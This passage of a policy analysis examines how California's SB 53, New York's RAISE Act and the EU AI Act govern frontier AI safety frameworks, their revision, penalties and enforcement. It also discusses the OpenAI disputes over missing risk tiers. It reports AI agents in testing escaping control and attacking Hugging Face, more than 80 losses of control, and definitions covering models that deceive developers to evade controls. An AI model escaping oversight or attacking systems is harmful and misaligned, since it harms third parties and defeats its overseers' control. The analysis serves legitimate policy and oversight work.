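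The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also follow any federal definition consistent with the act's purposes. Its recommendations have no force until the legislature passes a bill. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, so a recommendation made in January 2027 might not bind anyone until January 2028. By comparison, Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months.

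New York can move faster because, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, which may include additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could plausibly use this power to make developers announce a change before it takes effect, but it probably could not forbid the change, since that goes beyond reporting. From January 2028, the office must also report to the governor and legislature, with any recommendations for amending the act.

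The European Commission has more power over who is covered, because the AI Act lets it change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act also requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code of Practice "as appropriate", especially as technical standards emerge, but sets no timetable.

A fixed review cycle would make it harder for the AI Office to leave an outdated Code in place. It would also give companies regular opportunities to lobby for a weaker one. The office cannot make the Code much stricter without risking that signatories withdraw, because signing is voluntary and Meta, a large developer, has already declined to sign.

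Governments could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance which rules will apply as AI becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's February plans included proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as the risk increases. A legislature could, for example, require only publication at first and add compulsory outside testing once models reach a specified level of ability. However, experts may not be able to agree on when a model has reached that level, the same difficulty that led Anthropic to rewrite its own policy.

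## Whether developers are held to what they publish

Rules about revising a framework matter only if the developer has to follow the version in force. Until 2026, an American company that ignored its own safety policy risked little beyond bad publicity. In the eleven months since SB 53 took effect, a watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and California has sued the company over its testing practices. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on either dispute.

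### How a promise becomes binding

Under California's act, which AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes, and can face a fine if it doesn't. This makes developers' commitments enforceable without the legislature having to know them in advance. If Tarn writes that outside testers will have 20 business days with each model, the attorney general can enforce that commitment.

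The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what the company says afterwards, including in blog posts and interviews. The exception protects only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose Tarn's compliance officer announces that the testers had their 20 days, and she is wrong. If she relied on an access log with a software fault that nobody knew about, the exception should protect the company. If she never looked at the log, a court would probably not call her statement reasonable, even if she made it in good faith.

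SB 53 relies on the summary in the transparency report and does not require the certification that Anthropic proposed in 2025. A company could leave an awkward step out of the summary without writing anything plainly false. If certification were required, the company would have to either claim compliance or visibly decline to.

The act's penalties also don't apply to some of the companies it covers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines mentions only large developers. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue could therefore lie about its model's dangers without owing a fine under SB 53. The attorney general would have to rely on an older law, such as California's general ban on deceptive business practices.

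In the EU, the AI Act binds developers to their frameworks less directly. A signatory of the Code that ignores its framework loses its easiest way to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Officials can then ask whether the company assessed and reduced the risks, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that its framework promised little.

### What a breach can cost

Anthropic's 2025 proposal included a "right to cure", which would have given a company 30 days to correct a violation before it faced a penalty. This makes sense for paperwork. If Tarn forgets to post a revised framework, the public mainly needs the document, and a deadline is a quick way to get it. But if Tarn gave its testers 12 days instead of 20 and then released the model, another eight days of testing would not undo what users had already done with it. With a right to cure, a company would also risk little by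 a first breach, since it could wait until someone noticed before correcting it.

SB 53 doesn't give companies a right to avoid a fine by correcting a violation, but it ties each fine to the violation's severity, so the attorney general can still seek a small fine when a company promptly corrects a minor mistake. Maximum fines differ widely between California, New York and Europe.

| Law | Largest fine | For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue |
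|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a new model brought in 1 percent of its revenue, delaying the launch by three weeks would cost more than $11 million. A company that cared only about money would break its framework and pay the fine in either California or New York, even at New York's higher ceiling for repeat violations.

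The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 leaves open. If a company skips four promised assessments on each of three models, a court might count three violations or twelve, and even twelve would cost the company at most $12 million.

The European Commission can impose fines, demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules.

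### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each category, OpenAI assigns the model to one of three risk tiers, each with its own mitigations.

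In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year by releasing models without the assessments its framework promised. Forlini lists three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four categories. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that companies are free to choose their rules but then "have to follow through".

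OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI seems to mean that it did the promised work but organized it under different headings.

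That defence is plausible for cyberattacks, where the published rating is arguably more informative than a tier number. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. Loss of control is among SB 53's catastrophic risks, so if OpenAI assessed Astra for it, the system card should have included a summary. If OpenAI did no such assessment, it apparently failed to do what it promised in its framework.

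OpenAI could still argue that its framework allows the assessment to take another form, or that its published tests already contain the substance of the assessment. Whether either argument holds depends on the exact wording of the framework and on internal records that outsiders haven't seen. The Midas Project's allegation is serious and has public evidence behind it, but neither a court nor the attorney general has announced a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53.

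Harmful manipulation is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks. OpenAI's four risk categories, including this one, match the four in the European Code, which suggests that the company wrote one document for both places. It may therefore have made a European commitment enforceable in California. But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that the law does not make a promise about manipulation binding.

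A certificate would have made the dispute easier to settle, because OpenAI would have had to confirm before releasing Astra that it had implemented its framework, and someone inside the company would probably have asked where the tiers were. A right to cure might also have helped. OpenAI could have published the tiers within 30 days, and readers would have learned how it rated Astra's risk of escaping control.

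Only the attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53, so The Midas Project can publish its analysis but must rely on him to seek a fine.

### An attack that California's reporting rule missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

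This is because the definition used for reporting is slightly narrower than the one used to protect employees. It excludes thefts of a model's weights that cause only property damage.

| Kind of incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed danger, but the harm was apparently nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
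| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly, depending on how the agents escaped and what the test was for |

Only the last row has no minimum amount of harm, and the state could have read it more broadly. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and an attack by hundreds of agents also seems like evidence of increased risk. However, the definition requires deception, and a model that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone.

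Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that California had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. SB 1047 would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That definition is better for a warning system, because the state can learn as much from an escape that does little damage as from one that reaches a hospital.

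New York's amended law probably would not have covered the attack either, since it uses California's definitions, and its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents the law covers. The European Code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*) and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better than it fits California's definitions, though a company might dispute whether the Code covers an unreleased experimental model.

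Another weakness in SB 53 is that the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. The act partly addresses this by letting the public report incidents too, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review those reports.

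OpenAI has since told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the present rule, the state learned the figure only after it had begun an investigation. Most of those cases may have been trivial, and the state would gain little from an urgent report about each. But large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months, and they could include a list of such cases.

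### The investigation and the lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

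California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of these policies was the Preparedness Framework's commitment to continuous monitoring.

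OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said that the company took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point has some support, since METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). This is still a weakness, but OpenAI's conduct is harder to call unusual if many companies share it.

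The complaint's title page cites two older laws rather than SB 53, even though the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's power to abate a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community. Headwaters Wire reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which is the Unfair Competition Law's figure. Bonta therefore does not appear to be seeking SB 53's fines.

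SB 53 could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could help prove a claim under that law. Bonta could also try to add claims as the case proceeds. For now, though, the lawsuit does not test whether California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for fines, while a court applying the older laws can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Under those laws, the state also doesn't need to show that anyone misdescribed a danger large enough to count as catastrophic, and a company can be liable for a misleading business practice even if it acted in good faith. SB 53 expressly preserves these options. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that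 it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

The $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the total again depends on the number of violations. If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint also refers to roughly 17,600 hostile actions during the Hugging Face attack. If each of those counted, each defendant would owe $44 million, more than SB 53 would allow for 40 violations.

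Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes his overall account, and no court has decided whether its answers were adequate. If the allegation is true, it exposes a gap in SB 53, which requires a company to keep the information it redacts but gives the attorney general no express right to see it. The European Commission can fine a developer solely for withholding documents it has requested.

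A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so by early December the case had barely begun.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

SB 53's first year gives little reason to think that its fines deter large companies. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI released three models without assessments it had promised only weeks or months before, and would owe perhaps $3 million. Such a lapse might be careless rather than deliberate, but a penalty large enough to worry the company would have led someone to check.

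A lawsuit can deter a developer in addition to any fine, because it can expose internal emails, worry investors and occupy executives for years. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. SB 53 did not require the pause. The timing doesn't show whether the company was responding to the investigation, to criticism or to its own alarm, but the pause shows that a developer may accept a costly delay even when the legal penalty is only a small fine.

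The chance of getting caught probably matters as much as the size of the penalty. The Midas Project could find the missing tiers because OpenAI had promised something outsiders could check. If OpenAI was failing to monitor its experiments, a system card would not have shown it. To learn of breaches like that, the state depends on employees who come forward, auditors where the law requires them, or a victim such as Hugging Face.

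The dispute over the tiers strengthens the incentive to write vaguely, because the easiest way to avoid another accusation is to remove the tiers. OpenAI named four categories and three tiers, and within months an outsider could accuse it of breaking the law. Had it promised only to "consider relevant risks before deployment", the same system cards would have given the Midas Project almost no grounds for an accusation.

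Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks gives no good evidence yet that the act has made companies weaken their promises faster. The companies' next revisions will be better evidence, because they have now seen the Midas Project accuse OpenAI more than once of breaking a published framework. In February, as Fortune reported, the group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in its framework, and OpenAI based its reply on the framework's wording.

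The November lawsuit shows one limit on this strategy. Making fewer assurances helps protect a developer against a claim that it misled people, but helps much less against a claim of public nuisance, which depends on the danger the developer created. Companies will have a reason to test models safely, whatever they promise in their frameworks, if Bonta wins on the nuisance claim, but if he wins only because OpenAI's public statements were too reassuring, their lawyers will advise them to make fewer assurances.

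SB 53 requires OpenAI to review its framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by May 2027. Under the act, the company could start publishing the tiers, or it could delete them and post a justification within 30 days. OpenAI would still need measurable tiers for Europe, where it has signed the Code.
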